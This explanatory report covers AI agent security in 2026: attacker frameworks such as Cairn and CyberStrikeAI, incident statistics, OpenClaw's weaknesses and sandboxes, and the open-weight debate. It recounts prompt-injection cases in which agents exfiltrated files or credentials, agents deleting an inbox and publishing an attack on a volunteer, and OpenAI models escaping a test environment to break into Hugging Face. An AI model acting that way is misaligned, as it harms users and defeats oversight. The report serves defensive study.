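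Attackers' use of agents grew quickly in the second half of 2026. Sabin cites two security companies. Palo Alto Networks linked Chinese-speaking hackers to 25 operations that used Cairn against at least 19 organisations in August and September. CrowdStrike saw one group use another framework, Artex, to target more than 200 organisations in 11 days in October. The targeted organisations were not necessarily breached, but the FBI warned that some Artex users had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours.

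Government agencies disagree somewhat about what these frameworks change. In *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*, Otto (2026) reports guidance from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, that attackers still use the same methods against the same weaknesses, but can now do so faster and against more organisations. Italy's cybersecurity agency puts more emphasis on skill, saying that less experienced attackers can now achieve a reach that traditional hacking rarely allowed.

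However, the frameworks themselves take some skill to run. Ian Gray of the security company Flashpoint told Otto that criminals are "still figuring out" how to use them. On Russian-language forums, people ask for tutors, offer to work for free to learn, and look for uncensored models. If these posts are typical, many would-be attackers still can't use the software, even though it is free.

Gray expects criminals to start selling access to attack agents that are already set up. Ransomware spread in a similar way when its developers began renting it to people who could not have written it. Like the installation services for OpenClaw, a paid service would spare buyers the setup, so it would reduce the skill needed to run an attack agent more than another free download would.

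### The withdrawal of CyberStrikeAI

CyberStrikeAI was a free penetration testing framework. Its project page had an instruction to use it only on systems the user owned or had permission to test, but a downloaded program can't enforce that rule. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes one campaign in which attackers used it. The security company Kaspersky described another, against educational organisations in Africa and Latin America, in which the attackers gained full control of victims' networks.

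The Chinese security company ThreatBook bought CyberStrikeAI in late September 2026. On 26 November it announced that it was ending the open version immediately and had removed it from GitHub. It said it did this because attackers were using AI penetration testing tools, including CyberStrikeAI, at a speed and scale that had recently been unimaginable. ThreatBook offers a closed version with more features only to businesses whose identity it has verified.

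By then the project had more than 1,300 forks, which are copies under other users' GitHub accounts. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) found that some independent forks were still available four days after the announcement. Copies on people's own computers also remain, as they do when Hugging Face deletes an uncensored model.

The withdrawal may still have some effect. The copies will no longer get improvements from ThreatBook, and a novice may have trouble finding one that works. ThreatBook also warned that copies from other sources may not be safe. That risk applies to amateur attackers and also to honest testers who used the free version but don't qualify for the closed one.

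ThreatBook also had a commercial reason to make this change, since it now sells the only official version. Its concern about misuse may still have been sincere, because others had documented the attacks. But the decision is weak evidence that developers with nothing else to sell will voluntarily withdraw their free attack tools.

### Google's findings in November

In April 2026 Google said that fully agentic attacks on a mass scale were not yet common (Mitchell, 2026, *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats*). Its assessment had changed by 16 November, when its Threat Intelligence Group published *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). The report describes exploit_agent, a system Google's researchers found on an exposed server. Exploit_agent looked for newly fixed flaws in widely used software and attacked computers whose owners had not yet installed the fix.

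*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes an attack that Google believes was the first in which AI handled every stage without a person. A server linked to the attack held data stolen from victims, and the operator seemed particularly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google did not say how many organisations the system had successfully attacked.

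exploit_agent's creators combined several agents and both leading and locally run models into one system, which takes considerable skill, and nothing suggests they were novices. The concern is that less skilled people could use such a system once it exists. Google expects attackers to keep using these frameworks, partly because of their "low barrier to entry". It has also warned that the frameworks could make attacks more accessible to criminals with limited expertise, according to *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026).

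Google also found that the technology often works badly. When developers fixed two flaws in the programming language PHP on 21 October, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days. Most of them did not work, and AI had probably written them. Automated attacks also tend to leave traces that defenders can easily spot, which is a problem for a thief who wants to stay hidden for months but may not matter to one who needs only a few hours.

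Attackers don't necessarily need a special framework. In September, SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) described a group that assembled a system from an AI coding chatbot and written instructions, then used it to collect thousands of login credentials in under six hours. Withdrawing tools such as CyberStrikeAI can do little to prevent this, because almost every part of the system was an ordinary product or plain text.

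### 289 reported attacks

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) is a public record of attacks in which the attackers used, or probably used, AI. By 17 November 2026 it listed 289 attacks, more than half of them from that year.

| Year | Reported attacks | Attacks in which AI did some of the attack work itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

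At that rate, 2026 would end with about 200 reports, two and a half times as many as 2025. The share of reports in which AI did some of the attack work has grown even more, from 16% in 2025 to 45% in 2026. Over the whole period, AI ran 25 attacks on its own and 67 partly on its own. In the other 197, it only assisted a person, for example by imitating somebody's voice in a phone scam.

Google's claim of a first fully automated attack seems to conflict with those 25 cases, but Google probably used a stricter definition. It required AI to handle everything from finding the flaw to breaking in. Under a looser definition, an agent could reasonably count as working on its own if it carries out a whole attack after a person has chosen the victim and the method.

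The record gives each report one of three grades for the evidence that the attackers used AI:

- "Confirmed" (146 reports) means that the AI's provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator said so and had direct evidence, such as recovered instructions or the provider's own logs.
- "Strong" (110) means that a credible security company or agency inferred it from traces, such as code that looked AI-written.
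- "Suspected" (33) means that AI use is plausible but the evidence is thin or second-hand, or comes only from the attacker.

In a confirmed case, therefore, the attacker certainly used AI but may not have needed it. The grades also don't measure the attacker's skill, so the record can't show whether novices are behind the increase.

It is a count of published reports, according to its website, so it can rise even if the number of attacks doesn't. Security companies and journalists paid far more attention to AI in 2026 than in 2023, and companies that sell protection benefit from publishing alarming cases. Only 57 of the 289 attacks had reports from two or more independent publishers. The count also gives one fraudulent phone call the same weight as a campaign against 600 firewalls.

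Other biases make the count too low. Many victims never find out that an attacker used AI, or prefer not to say so. An attacker who runs an open-weight model privately leaves no logs with a provider, which removes one of the main ways to confirm a case. The record may therefore miss more attacks that used open models than closed ones. More than half of its entries don't name a model.

The increase is probably real, since several governments and competing companies reported it within a few weeks of one another. But the table does not establish that attacks with AI more than doubled in a year.

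### Closed models lower the floor too

None of the three attackers depended entirely on open models, and two seem to have used only commercial services.

| Case | Models | Software around the models |
|---|---|---|
| 600 firewalls | At least two commercial AI services | AI-written scripts and older free hacking tools |
| 14 companies | Anthropic's Claude, with some use of OpenAI's Codex | The companies' own coding agents |
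| Over 100 companies | DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude Code | Cairn, a free framework |
| exploit_agent | Leading models and locally run ones | A custom system |

The 14-company case is the clearest. The evidence of low skill is strongest for this attacker, and he used two popular products from closed-model companies as supplied. He did not need an uncensored model or a free attack framework, and he could have done the same thing if open-weight models had not existed.

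Skilled attackers have also used closed models. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, according to MSSP Alert's *Google: Threat Groups Will Accelerate Their Use of AI in 2026*. The AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at four to six important decisions in each attempt.

That case also shows the advantage of a closed model, because Anthropic could see what the group was doing. SecurityBrief US reports that Google disabled accounts and other resources to disrupt several of the campaigns it had found, and used what it learned to improve its safeguards.

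This control has limits. The firewall attacker used at least two services, so losing one account would not have ended the campaign. If Anthropic had cut off access to Claude, the hacker who targeted online shops could have carried on with DeepSeek, whose models are open-weight. In the 14-company case, it was the owner of a hacked server who raised the alarm, after the attacker had run over 1,000 sessions.

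Attackers can also conceal themselves by stealing real customers' access to AI. Matthews reports that some victims were charged more than $100,000 in a single day, and up to $1 million in total. An attacker with stolen access would have paid nothing for the $5,000 campaign. The provider can still close the account, but at first the theft looks like a sudden increase in a legitimate customer's use.

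In September, the consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network (Constantin 2026, *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*). Only Anthropic's Claude Mythos succeeded, until the testers added a cheap framework that closed the gap with the other models. AutoGPT's history suggested that an agent's ability comes mostly from its model, but this result suggests that good software can make up for a weaker model in hacking, at least once the model is capable enough. A free framework could then be dangerous even if the best models stay closed.

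### What a trial with novices would have to measure

Case reports can't show how the same people would have done without AI. Booz Allen's test can't either, because it compared models and included no novices. In a controlled trial, researchers would randomly assign people with no security training to different kinds of help, then ask them to break into practice networks of varying difficulty.

One group in the trial would need access to ordinary web searches and the older free hacking tools, which already allow some attacks on weak passwords. A second would get a closed model with its safeguards on, and a third an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. Half of each AI group would also get a ready-made attack framework. Comparing the groups would show how much of the effect comes from AI in general, how much from open weights and how much from free software. The trial would have to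 run for days, because the agents in the $5,000 campaign typically needed 23 hours to get in.

Existing trials of AI coding help, such as the one by Jost and colleagues, are a poor guide to how well novices can attack with agents, because attacking gives a novice much clearer feedback than defending does. An attacker soon finds out whether a break-in has worked and can have the agent try again.

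## How safety practice spreads through the same tools

An agent may have avoided trouble because its settings are good or because nobody has tried to break in. Owners therefore depend heavily on what other people find out and share.

Free software makes it easier to share safety practices. Anyone can inspect a free framework's code, report a flaw and propose a fix. Users can advise one another in forums, and other developers can release a safer version or give away testing tools. The maintainers can also change a default setting, which protects new owners who know nothing about security. But warnings and advice help only if owners see, understand and act on them.

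### What OpenClaw's users reported and recommended

Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,*, studied public discussion of OpenClaw's security. The three researchers, from York University in Canada, worked in four steps:

1. They collected more than 25,000 posts from 13 Reddit forums, dating from January to July 2026, and had two open-weight models look for security concerns. Both models picked out the same 1,218 posts.
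2. Two people checked each of these, and a third settled disagreements. They kept 162 posts that described a concrete problem.
3. They checked 358 issues (bug reports and requests) that carried a security label on OpenClaw's GitHub page, and kept 180.
4. They matched the problems to a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. One report can describe several, so they counted 521 weaknesses of 59 types.

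After problems with access, the largest groups were leaks of sensitive information (18.4%) and injection (16.7%), in which the software fails to separate untrusted content from instructions. A few problems were typical of agents. In one, a user's agent got stuck retrying a task overnight and used about 2 million tokens in six hours.

The researchers did not test whether an attacker could exploit these reported weaknesses. People are more likely to post about failures they notice, so the counts don't measure how common each problem is among all owners.

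Of the 180 GitHub issues, 137 (76%) were closed when the researchers collected them. One fix added a screen that shows the agent's pending actions and requires approval. Another improved logs that had made a prompt injection hard to trace. The share of issues fixed is probably below 76%, because OpenClaw's security guide lists several kinds of report that the maintainers close without action, such as prompt injections that don't get past any of the software's access controls.

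The 162 Reddit posts had 1,787 comments, of which 315 contained practical security advice. Akhond and colleagues divided this advice into 543 suggestions and grouped them into seven strategies.

| Strategy | Share of suggestions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the agent's access | 27% | Give it a GitHub key that can only propose changes |
| Isolate it | 17% | Run it in a container with read-only access |
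| Monitor it | 14% | Record its actions so that people can check them later |
| Distrust add-ons | 12% | Write skill packages instead of downloading them |
| Protect credentials | 10% | Keep real passwords out of experiments |
| Require approval | 10% | Have it ask before making any changes |
| Restrict the network | 10% | Keep its control page off the public internet |

This is sensible advice, but the researchers didn't measure how many people followed it. The 162 posts are also only about 0.6% of those collected, so even if the models missed some, a person browsing these forums for help with OpenClaw would mostly find posts about other things.

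Akhond and colleagues see the repeated advice as a sign that users are compensating for missing safeguards. They recommend building those safeguards into the software.

### Version 2.0 and the sandbox

For most of OpenClaw's history, its maintainers could deliver a fix within days. According to its announcement of version 2.0, they published 106 releases in 230 days. They then published nothing for nearly seven weeks, until version 2.0 came out on 30 August, so any fixes they finished in that period reached most owners late.

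OpenClaw did become safer in some ways. In March, a writer for Cisco (2026) praised its stronger isolation and better marketplace moderation and said it was "maturing responsibly", but would still use it in a company only with additional controls. GCVE's catalogue entry *CVE-2026-41377* (2026) describes a flaw that the maintainers fixed at the end of that month. Until then, if a plugin's security scan failed, OpenClaw showed a warning but let the owner install the plugin anyway.

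TechSpot lists further improvements in version 2.0. When the software asks the owner for passwords or keys, it now keeps them out of the chat history and away from the model. It also shows where a plugin comes from before installing it and cancels an earlier approval if an automated task starts to behave differently.

The sandbox, a closed-off environment in which the agent can run commands, stayed off by default. The Register, a technology news site, was among the release's critics. It objected to this default and to the unencrypted storage of passwords and keys.

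OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* confirms that a new installation runs commands directly on the owner's computer without asking. The maintainers chose this default because they regard OpenClaw as a personal assistant for one trusted person. They can reasonably assume that whoever gives the orders is trusted, but not that everything the agent reads is trustworthy, as they acknowledge in their security guide.

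There are practical reasons to leave OpenClaw's sandbox off. It needs Docker or similar software, which many beginners would have to install first, and its default settings block internet access. With those settings, the agent that transcribed a journalist's voice memos could not have downloaded the program it needed. A compulsory sandbox would make OpenClaw safer but harder to set up and less useful.

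### What a container stops

Gavriel Cohen, a software engineer, designed NanoClaw, a free alternative to OpenClaw, on the assumption that any agent could be malicious. In *Don't trust AI agents*, Cohen (2026) argues that developers should treat every agent this way and limit the damage it can do.

NanoClaw runs each agent in its own container. The agent can see only the folders its owner has shared, and NanoClaw blocks the places where passwords and keys are commonly stored, in case the owner shares one by mistake. NanoClaw keeps the list of permitted folders where the agent can't change it. After each job, it destroys the container, along with any malicious program the agent has installed inside.

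Running the agent in a container would have helped against the fake weather package on ClawHub, which sent the agent's credentials file to a stranger. The package could not have opened that file unless it was in the container too. But an agent in a container still needs access to whatever its job requires. If it can manage a mailbox, the container won't stop it from deleting the mail, as Summer Yue's agent did. The agent MJ Rathbun ran on an isolated machine and still published an attack on a volunteer.

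Least privilege, the principle of giving an agent only the access its task needs, helps in some of these cases. If Yue's agent had been able to read and label emails but not delete them, it could not have emptied her inbox. The principle helps less when harmful and useful actions need the same permission, since an agent that is allowed to answer the landlord can also send the landlord something private.

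Even a strong barrier can have a gap where it meets the outside world. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes such a gap in Claude Cowork, a product for office work. Cowork ran the agent in a virtual machine, which separates it from the rest of the computer more strictly than a container does, and let it contact only approved internet addresses. The approved addresses included Anthropic's own, which Claude needs to work.

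An outside party showed that an attacker could plant a file containing hidden instructions and the attacker's access key in the user's shared folder. Claude read the file and uploaded others from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed this because the upload address was on the approved list. Anthropic has since changed the filter to reject any key other than the virtual machine's own.

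The container can also fail. HEAL Security, a cybersecurity website, describes a flaw in OpenClaw's Docker sandbox, fixed in January, that let an agent break out and reach the rest of the machine. So Cohen goes too far when he says an agent can't escape its container whatever the settings, although he accepts that isolation does not remove all risk.

Cohen also promotes NanoClaw's small size. It has about 3,000 lines of code, compared with about 400,000 for OpenClaw, so a competent developer can read all of it in an afternoon. It is this short partly because it relies on Anthropic's agent software for much of the work. Owners who can't read code don't benefit directly from the small size, but the container protects them too.

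### How safer versions performed

Pirch and colleagues tested OpenClaw and three alternatives in the spring of 2026, mostly with the recommended default settings. IronClaw is designed for security, Nanobot is designed for simplicity, and NemoClaw puts OpenClaw inside a protective layer. The researchers tried 16 attacks on each agent, either by sending it messages or by installing a malicious skill package. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

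| Agent | GitHub stars, May 2026 | Attacks that worked | Attacks that failed | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 366,200 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| NemoClaw | 19,900 | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| IronClaw | 12,100 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Nanobot | 41,300 | 7 | 8 | 1 |

All three alternatives prevented attackers from stealing stored credentials or rewriting the agent's own code. None of the four could keep one user's data from another user or stop the agent from messaging outsiders. IronClaw avoided some attacks only because it lacked the features they targeted. The researchers turned on Nanobot's sandbox, which is off by default, because Nanobot's documentation recommends using it on Linux. The test came before OpenClaw 2.0 and did not include NanoClaw.

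The safer versions attracted much less interest than the original. IronClaw and NemoClaw together had less than a tenth as many stars as OpenClaw. According to Nobile (2026), a developer's personal website, NanoClaw had more than 29,000 stars and 250,000 downloads by June. Stars and downloads are a poor measure of use, and OpenClaw had a head start and far more publicity, so the difference doesn't prove that people rejected the safer options.

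At least one safer version of OpenClaw takes little extra work to install. According to NVIDIA's *What OpenClaw Agents Mean for Every Organization*, a single command installs NemoClaw, which includes OpenClaw and a protective layer called OpenShell. NVIDIA also contributes security code to OpenClaw, which now accepts OpenShell as one of its sandbox options. Work on the safer version has therefore also helped owners of the original, but only those who turn the sandbox on.

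### Commercial agents have the same weaknesses

Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues write in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) that developers of commercial agents often take inspiration from influential open projects or copy their code directly. If so, both flaws and fixes can reach people who have never heard of the original project. But a company that copied the code before a flaw was fixed won't get the fix unless it copies that too.

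The researchers, who work at IBM, tested two commercial products in 2025. One was an assistant that finds and repairs software bugs. The researchers hid instructions in a bug report, where the assistant would read them but people viewing the normal web page would not see them. This let the researchers run their own commands on the system that hosted the assistant. The assistant's developers had argued that a user who asked it to look at a report was consenting to everything it then did.

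The other product let customers build agents. Its container, like the first product's, was not properly closed off. It had unrestricted internet access and kept data between sessions, so one customer could have found files left by another.

Eykholt and colleagues conclude that commercial agents have weaknesses similar to those of open ones, despite stricter development and review. They tested only two products, which is too few to show how common this is. They also didn't trace any flaw back to an open project, and the companies may have made the same mistakes independently. The researchers recommend giving developers ready-made, secure sandboxes that take very little code to add, instead of expecting every developer to become a security expert.

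### Free tools and what they achieve

People who run OpenClaw have several free security tools. One is the audit command, which checks for problems such as a weak gateway password or settings that let strangers give the agent orders. It can fix a few problems automatically, such as by restricting open group chats and tightening file permissions, but it does not turn on the sandbox.

The audit can also give false reassurance. Pirch and colleagues found that its scan for one dangerous type of code detected that code only when it was written on a single line in a particular way, so an attacker could escape detection by changing the layout.

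OpenClaw's security guide also includes strict settings that it says take 60 seconds to apply. These keep the gateway local and stop the agent from running commands, automating tasks or working with files. An owner who wants the agent to do more has to turn these abilities back on one at a time, and deciding which are safe takes some of the knowledge that the ready-made settings were meant to replace.

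Anthropic built a sandbox for Claude Code that lets the agent work freely in the project folder but blocks internet access by default, and published the code for others to use. The sandbox reduced requests for approval by 84%. This should help prevent accidents, because the professional testers caught fewer dangerous commands after seeing many requests, but the 84% figure doesn't measure accidents themselves.

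In an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code routine-looking instructions that included sending login details to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. It had no hidden text to detect, because the instructions came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network access would reliably prevent this kind of attack.

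Shareable instructions can also improve security. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, adding a security skill package to the agent framework more than halved the rate at which old flaws returned. It is unclear from these results how many beginners use such tools.

### How quickly owners install fixes

On 29 January 2026, OpenClaw released the fix for a flaw that exposed an owner's access token. On 9 February, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported SecurityScorecard's scan of exposed instances. According to HEAL Security's figures from that scan, 78% still ran a version with an older name, so at most 22% had the new version less than two weeks after its release.

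The share of owners who updated may have been even lower, because the number of exposed instances was growing quickly and some of the 22% were probably new installations that never had the flaw. But people who leave a control page open to the internet may be less careful than other owners, and some of the old copies may have been abandoned experiments. A single count from February can't show how quickly owners install updates now.

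Delays in installing fixes are dangerous partly because attackers can learn from a public fix where the flaw was, and systems such as exploit_agent look for computers that don't have the fix yet.

According to TechSpot, version 2.0 changed how OpenClaw stores conversations, which makes it hard to return to an older version, so the project recommends making and checking a backup before updating. Updating an old copy safely therefore takes more work than installing a new one, which gave owners another reason to put off the update, besides the risk of breaking a working agent.

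Professionals delay as well, as the scans of n8n and Cleo servers showed, so publishing a fix is not enough to protect either group.

### Does the advice reach beginners?

Most of the advice Akhond and colleagues collected seems better suited to people who already know something about security. Setting up a read-only container, creating a restricted GitHub key and interpreting an agent's logs all take technical skill. A beginner could connect fewer accounts or avoid strangers' skill packages. Telling the agent to ask before acting is also easy, but Yue did that and her agent lost the instruction.

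Many owners may never see these forums. Techzine reports that 37% of the exposed instances in SecurityScorecard's February scan were in China, where the authorities block Reddit. Chinese owners have their own forums, but the York study does not cover them.

Reading the advice may not be enough either. Colin Shea-Blymyer told Fortune (2026) that OpenClaw's developers try to keep users alert, but that most average users are unlikely to fully understand the problems. Sophos' *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security* says that even organisations with deep security experience would struggle to make OpenClaw safe while keeping it useful. Sophos has an interest in saying this because it sells security products, but Pirch and colleagues also found that secure operation took detailed knowledge and careful configuration. Wu and colleagues' survey suggested that people who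 know about the danger are not always cautious.

None of these studies followed beginners to see what advice they found and used. Some beginners probably get help from the friend or company that installs the agent for them.

Beginners can also benefit from expert advice they haven't read, if developers build it into the product. The approval screen added after a GitHub report is available to owners who never saw the report. Anthropic made a similar decision for Cowork. It reasoned that office workers can't be expected to judge technical commands, so it gave them an always-on barrier instead of relying on their approval.

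Cowork is a closed product, so this kind of protection doesn't depend on openness. Open development lets more people find problems and try solutions, while a company that runs the software on its own servers can give every customer a fix at once. When OpenClaw's maintainers improve a default, new owners get it automatically, but existing owners have to update, and the update may keep their old settings.

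## Does wider access do more harm than good?

The releases that improved OpenClaw's defaults also made it easier to install, so each new agent may be safer while more people run one. Whether the net effect is good depends on how much harm unsafe agents do, how much people benefit from agents, and what they would have used instead. In 2026, some of the largest AI companies argued in public about the same question for open-weight models.

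### Difficulty as a filter

One argument against easy access is that difficulty used to keep careless people out. The training company QA called technical competence a "natural control" in its sponsored post on ISACA's blog. QA also points out that an agent acts with its owner's real credentials and permissions, so security software has trouble telling harmful actions from normal ones. If damage is hard to detect, it helps to have fewer careless owners.

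The difficulty of making uncensored models probably held some people back, since the number of these models rose sharply after the release of a one-command tool for making them. Nobody had to enforce this barrier, and it worked even on people nobody could identify.

But the barrier kept out people who couldn't install software, including careful people who meant well, and did little to stop expert attackers. Nobody can restore it now, because the free software is already on too many computers. QA doesn't suggest trying, and instead recommends read-only access by default and protective software such as NemoClaw.

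The argument about open-weight models is more about losing control than about skill. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Anthropic published a warning in September about GLM-5.3, a model the Chinese company Z.ai had released in August. Anthropic considered it a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours caution about open models, while Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wants the United States to develop more of them.

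### The case for openness

In July 2026, Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and other companies signed an open letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed later, but Anthropic did not, as Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*. The week before the letter, OpenAI models had escaped from a sealed-off environment during an internal test and broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had not directed the attack and did not know about it for several days.

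Both sides can cite this incident. It shows that a company can lose control of a model without releasing the weights. But many people expect open-weight models to match that model's ability within three to six months, and their developers could not withdraw them after release.

Keeping a product closed doesn't guarantee that its maker is careful. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents, 23 of them fully closed, using public information and correspondence with their developers. The researchers found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. The developers may have run tests without publishing the results, but customers can't check. OpenClaw's open code let outsiders find hundreds of flaws, although owners still had to install the fixes.

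Supporters of open models also argue that concentrated control is dangerous in itself. In the July letter, published by Microsoft (2026), the companies argue that open weights create competition among model developers, cloud providers and chip makers, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) adds that universities have almost no access to the most advanced systems, even though these systems build on university research.

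Agents already depend on very few companies. Nearly all those in the Index ran on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, so a price rise, an outage or a loss of safety in one model family could affect many products at once. Staufer and colleagues point out that this concentration also helps safety testers, who have fewer models to examine. Open weights spread power only to a limited extent, because the largest models still need expensive chips that few companies make.

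Some defenders of openness think critics exaggerate the danger. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* argues that getting text from a model is not the main obstacle to making biological or chemical weapons, because an attacker also needs practical expertise, a laboratory, materials and equipment. This is a good argument about those weapons, but it doesn't apply to hacking, where an agent can do nearly all the work from a computer.

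The leading participants in this dispute have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open ones. Artzi (2026) complains in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest on all sides has kept the discussion shallow. A useful way to deepen it is to ask what a particular release adds to a particular danger.

### The marginal risk test

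Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, designed a test of this added harm, or marginal risk, compared with alternatives such as closed models, older software or a web search. It has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Work out how large the risk is without open models.
3. List the existing defences, such as spam filters or laws.
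4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, or get past those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk, perhaps with the help of open models.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

The researchers checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had not completed every step of the test, though this didn't prove those studies wrong. The studies had covered different steps and made different assumptions, which helped explain why experts disagreed.

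Kapoor and colleagues also judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws. Attackers already had free tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and the researchers knew of no attacker who had used an open model successfully. They reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people. Open models ran on ordinary laptops and made these images much easier for non-experts to create, and there were already documented victims.

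#### A framework: Cairn

The same test applies to Cairn, the free framework that a hacker used to break into the websites of more than 100 companies for about $5,000. The threat is one person attacking many websites cheaply. Without Cairn, that person would still have had free hacking tools and commercial coding agents, which were enough for a novice to breach 14 companies. Existing defences include strong passwords and timely software updates, and if the attacker rents a closed model, the provider can close the account.

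Cairn adds a lot of risk compared with having no AI agents, but probably less compared with having only commercial coding agents. The added risk over coding agents is probably mostly a matter of scale, because Cairn lets several agents share what they find and keep working on a target. Website owners can defend themselves in familiar ways, but thousands of them would have to do it. The main uncertainty is how many sites the same hacker could have breached with a coding agent alone, which nobody has measured.

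#### A model: GLM-5.3

An attacker can turn a published security fix into a working attack before users install the fix. Skilled people could already do this by hand. The Firefox test that Epoch AI reported is fairly strong evidence that GLM-5.3 makes it easier, but it doesn't show what a novice could do or how often criminals have used the model this way.

GLM-5.3 is riskier than a closed model of similar ability because no provider can screen requests or close accounts. In October it was also the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index, so its release gave attackers hacking ability they could not download elsewhere. Since November they have been able to download Kimi K3.1 Pro instead, so deleting every copy of GLM-5.3 would now achieve little.

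These results also suggest that the low rating from 2024 is out of date. Kapoor and colleagues had assumed that defenders would continue to have better tools than attackers and would invest in using them. Defenders with access to the best closed models still have an advantage of some months, but many owners take longer than that to install a fix. Brookings, an American think tank, published the view that people calling for restrictions on Chinese open-weight models cite "little to no supporting evidence" of a security threat. There is now good evidence of what the models can do, but much less evidence of how much harm they have caused.

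The test has limits, which its designers acknowledge. It doesn't compare the added risk with the benefits of a release, and it can't account for dangers nobody has thought of. It also covers only deliberate misuse, so it leaves out accidents such as an agent deleting a user's inbox.

### More agents, but safer ones

A simple model can include accidents as well:

**expected harm = number of agents × share that are unsafe × average harm of an unsafe agent**

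In an example with invented numbers, easier software increases the number of agents tenfold, while better defaults reduce the share that are unsafe from 50% to 20%.

| | Before | After | Needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Unsafe share | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| Unsafe agents | 500 | 2,000 | 500 |

The typical agent is much safer than before, but there are four times as many unsafe ones. If the average harm per unsafe agent stays the same, total harm is also four times as high. For total harm to stay at its old level, the unsafe share would have to fall from 50% to 5%. Alternatively, the share could stay at 20% if the average harm fell to a quarter of its old level, for example because sandboxes limited the damage each agent could do.

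Internet scans, such as Censys's counts of exposed OpenClaw instances, roughly measure the product of the first two factors for at least one kind of unsafe agent. The average harm is much harder to estimate because it depends on what each owner has connected to the agent. It may also rise as models become more capable and owners connect more accounts.

The model leaves out benefits, which can change the answer. Suppose each agent in the example saves its owner $100 worth of work, and each unsafe one does $150 of harm. Wider access then raises harm from $75,000 to $300,000, but it also raises benefits from $100,000 to $1 million, so the net benefit grows from $25,000 to $700,000. With these numbers of agents, wider access increases the net benefit as long as the average harm per unsafe agent is below $600. However, owners get most of the benefits, while some of the harm falls on other people,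 such as the customer who lost a place on a gym's waiting list.

Past incidents can also be a poor guide to average harm when disasters are rare. Suppose one unsafe agent in 10,000 causes $10 million of damage and the rest cause none. The average harm is then $1,000 per unsafe agent, which is above the $600 limit, so wider access does more harm than good. But if the agents fail independently, the chance of at least one disaster is only about 5% with 500 unsafe agents and 18% with 2,000. In either case, there would most likely be no incidents to count, so the agents would look harmless.

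Many real agents share the same software, so they don't fail independently. A flaw in a popular framework or a malicious skill package can affect thousands of agents at once. The model also treats all unsafe agents alike, but better defaults don't help with agents that people build to do harm.

### Between open and closed

Some people support openness but object to certain kinds of agent. *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* (2025), by researchers at Hugging Face, a company whose business depends on people sharing models, recommends that nobody develop fully autonomous agents. The researchers rank systems by how much control people give up, from programs where the model's output has no effect on what happens next to fully autonomous agents, where the model can write and run new code without being limited to options the developer has chosen. They say this would let the model override human control.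 They accept that agents in between may be worth the risk, depending on their tasks and on how much control people keep.

By this definition, OpenClaw is at the highest level because it can change its own code and runs commands without asking by default. A closed coding agent comes close to that level when its user turns off the permission checks, so the researchers' objection applies to both open and closed products. It is probably too late to stop people from developing such agents, but the researchers' reasoning still supports limiting what an agent's code can access.

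Other proposals would make access to model weights depend on evidence of safety. *Beyond the binary*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes that most models stay open, while the most capable ones go only to researchers whose credentials the developer has checked. Medical databases such as the UK Biobank already share sensitive data this way. Other researchers could experiment with a model in a sandbox without downloading the weights.

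The think tank doesn't expect licence terms to prevent misuse. Meta's licence prohibited military uses of its open models, but people allegedly used them for military purposes anyway. The think tank also accepts that some future models may be too dangerous for any level of open access.

Graded release has two problems. It works only if competing developers take part, because one company can publish a model as capable as the one another withholds. The Centre for Future Generations calls for common standards for this reason. Graded release would also shut out people without an institution behind them, and somebody would have to decide which researchers to trust. This would preserve some of the concentration of power that supporters of open models want to reduce.

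### Whom the rules bind

Governments can try to influence several different parties, and an anonymous hobbyist is a hard test for any rule.

| Party bound | Example | What it could do about an anonymous hobbyist |
|---|---|---|
| User | China's limits on OpenClaw in state bodies and banks | Nothing, unless the hobbyist works there |
| Framework developer | A duty to ship safe defaults | Protect a hobbyist who keeps the defaults |
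| Model developer | Safety tests and graded release | Limit which models the hobbyist can download, but only before release |
| Host | Takedowns, or closing accounts on rented machines | Remove the easiest download or cut off the machine |
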